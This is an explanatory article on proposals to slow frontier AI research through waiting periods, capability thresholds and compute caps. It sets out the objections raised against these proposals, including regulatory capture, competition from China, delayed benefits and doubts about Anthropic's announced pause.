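Another reason to wait before capabilities research is that its discoveries cannot be undone. OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o, but if a new model discovers a better training method in its first week, the researchers will still know the method after the model is withdrawn. Any wait therefore has to come before the research. With an ordinary release, the company can begin with a few customers and withdraw the model if they misuse it, though it cannot undo an attack that has already happened.

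### Limits on ability or computing power

A company can also tie its pace to its safeguards instead of the calendar. VandeHei and Allen describe a memo in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, co-founders of OpenAI, call for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. A company would have to prove that its safeguards work before crossing the next threshold. Unlike a waiting period, this requirement would limit the size of each step, and a company that is slow to develop safeguards could not proceed just because time has passed.

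Deciding what counts as proof is difficult. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training or release when the risk is unacceptable. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes over individual decisions, because nobody can yet measure these risks well. A waiting period is cruder, but anyone with access to a company's records can check whether 60 days have passed.

Computing power is easier to measure than risk. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies report how they use their computing power and that auditors verify the reports. Companies would then have to shift most of their capacity from capabilities research to uses such as serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay the period of fastest progress by a year, about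 three times the delay that Gould and Bostock found for the 60-day wait. The cap slows the research itself, so researchers cannot make up for it by continuing with an older model.

### Objections to the plan

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep smaller competitors out. He argues that big laboratories can afford the fixed costs of the rules, while businesses that make many small custom models cannot.

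This is a fair objection to compulsory assessments and audits, if they apply to small models. It is a weaker objection to the waiting period, which mainly burdens companies that use frontier models to build better ones. A business that adapts someone else's model would not have to wait. But exempting every small model is also risky. Safety advocates point out that people can download some of them and remove their protections.

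Amodei also says that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the new rules should not shield a company from lawsuits, in passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company seeking protection might be expected to want the opposite on both points.

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) summarises a different objection that Sacks had made in September, that companies do not need the government's permission to slow down. Anthropic's voluntary delays partly answer this. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of AI companies, answers it more fully by saying that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. The employees asked the US government to support international work on the tools for a joint slowdown.

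It is uncertain whether rivals would join a slowdown. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that there is "zero chance" of one and that Elon Musk would never agree to it. Musk has since backed the direction of Amodei's September proposal, though doing so is much easier than delaying a product. Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown would require the participation of several leading laboratories in several countries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

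Competition from China makes it harder for American companies to slow down. Amodei says they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a 60-day wait delayed American companies by 126 days and did not affect Chinese ones, it would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they learn from American models and could steal American methods, so they would have less to copy. The main question is how much they would slow, which depends partly on how well American companies protect their weights.

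Slower progress also postpones benefits, and Amodei, who began as a biologist, gives medicine as his reason for entering the field. The loss from a short delay is probably small compared with the stakes. Suppose advanced AI would bring equal benefits every day for the next 50 years, or none at all if it went wrong. A delay of 126 days would lose about 0.7 percent of the benefits. With an 80 percent chance of success, the delay is worthwhile if it raises that chance to 80.6 percent. This calculation assumes that companies use the time to make AI safer, and patients who would have been cured in those four months would still be harmed.

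Other critics think the waits are far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models will take AI beyond human control. Even if all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, the waits would add only 84 days in total. Häggström compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the only safe choice is to stop.

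As with the earlier edge that can be crossed only once, slowing down helps only if companies can use the extra time to detect danger earlier or get better at stopping. Amodei's case therefore depends on safety work making real progress during the delay. Amodei had earlier suggested that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock point out that the proposed waits would not provide that much time. Lifland expects even a year or two to be too little, and wants a pause followed by an attempt to negotiate an international agreement.

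Some readers doubt that Anthropic has slowed. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one asks whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose such a public statement if it were false. Larsen and Dean propose verified reports of computing use, which would be more reliable evidence.

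Another commenter defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic stays in the race and a 60 percent chance if it leaves. Stopping then looks like a mistake. But Häggström and others who favour stopping hope it would also raise the alarm. If success were 95 percent likely once everyone slowed down, Anthropic should stop if doing so had more than a 57 percent chance of persuading them to slow down. These numbers are illustrative, and a company has an obvious interest in believing it is safer than its rivals.
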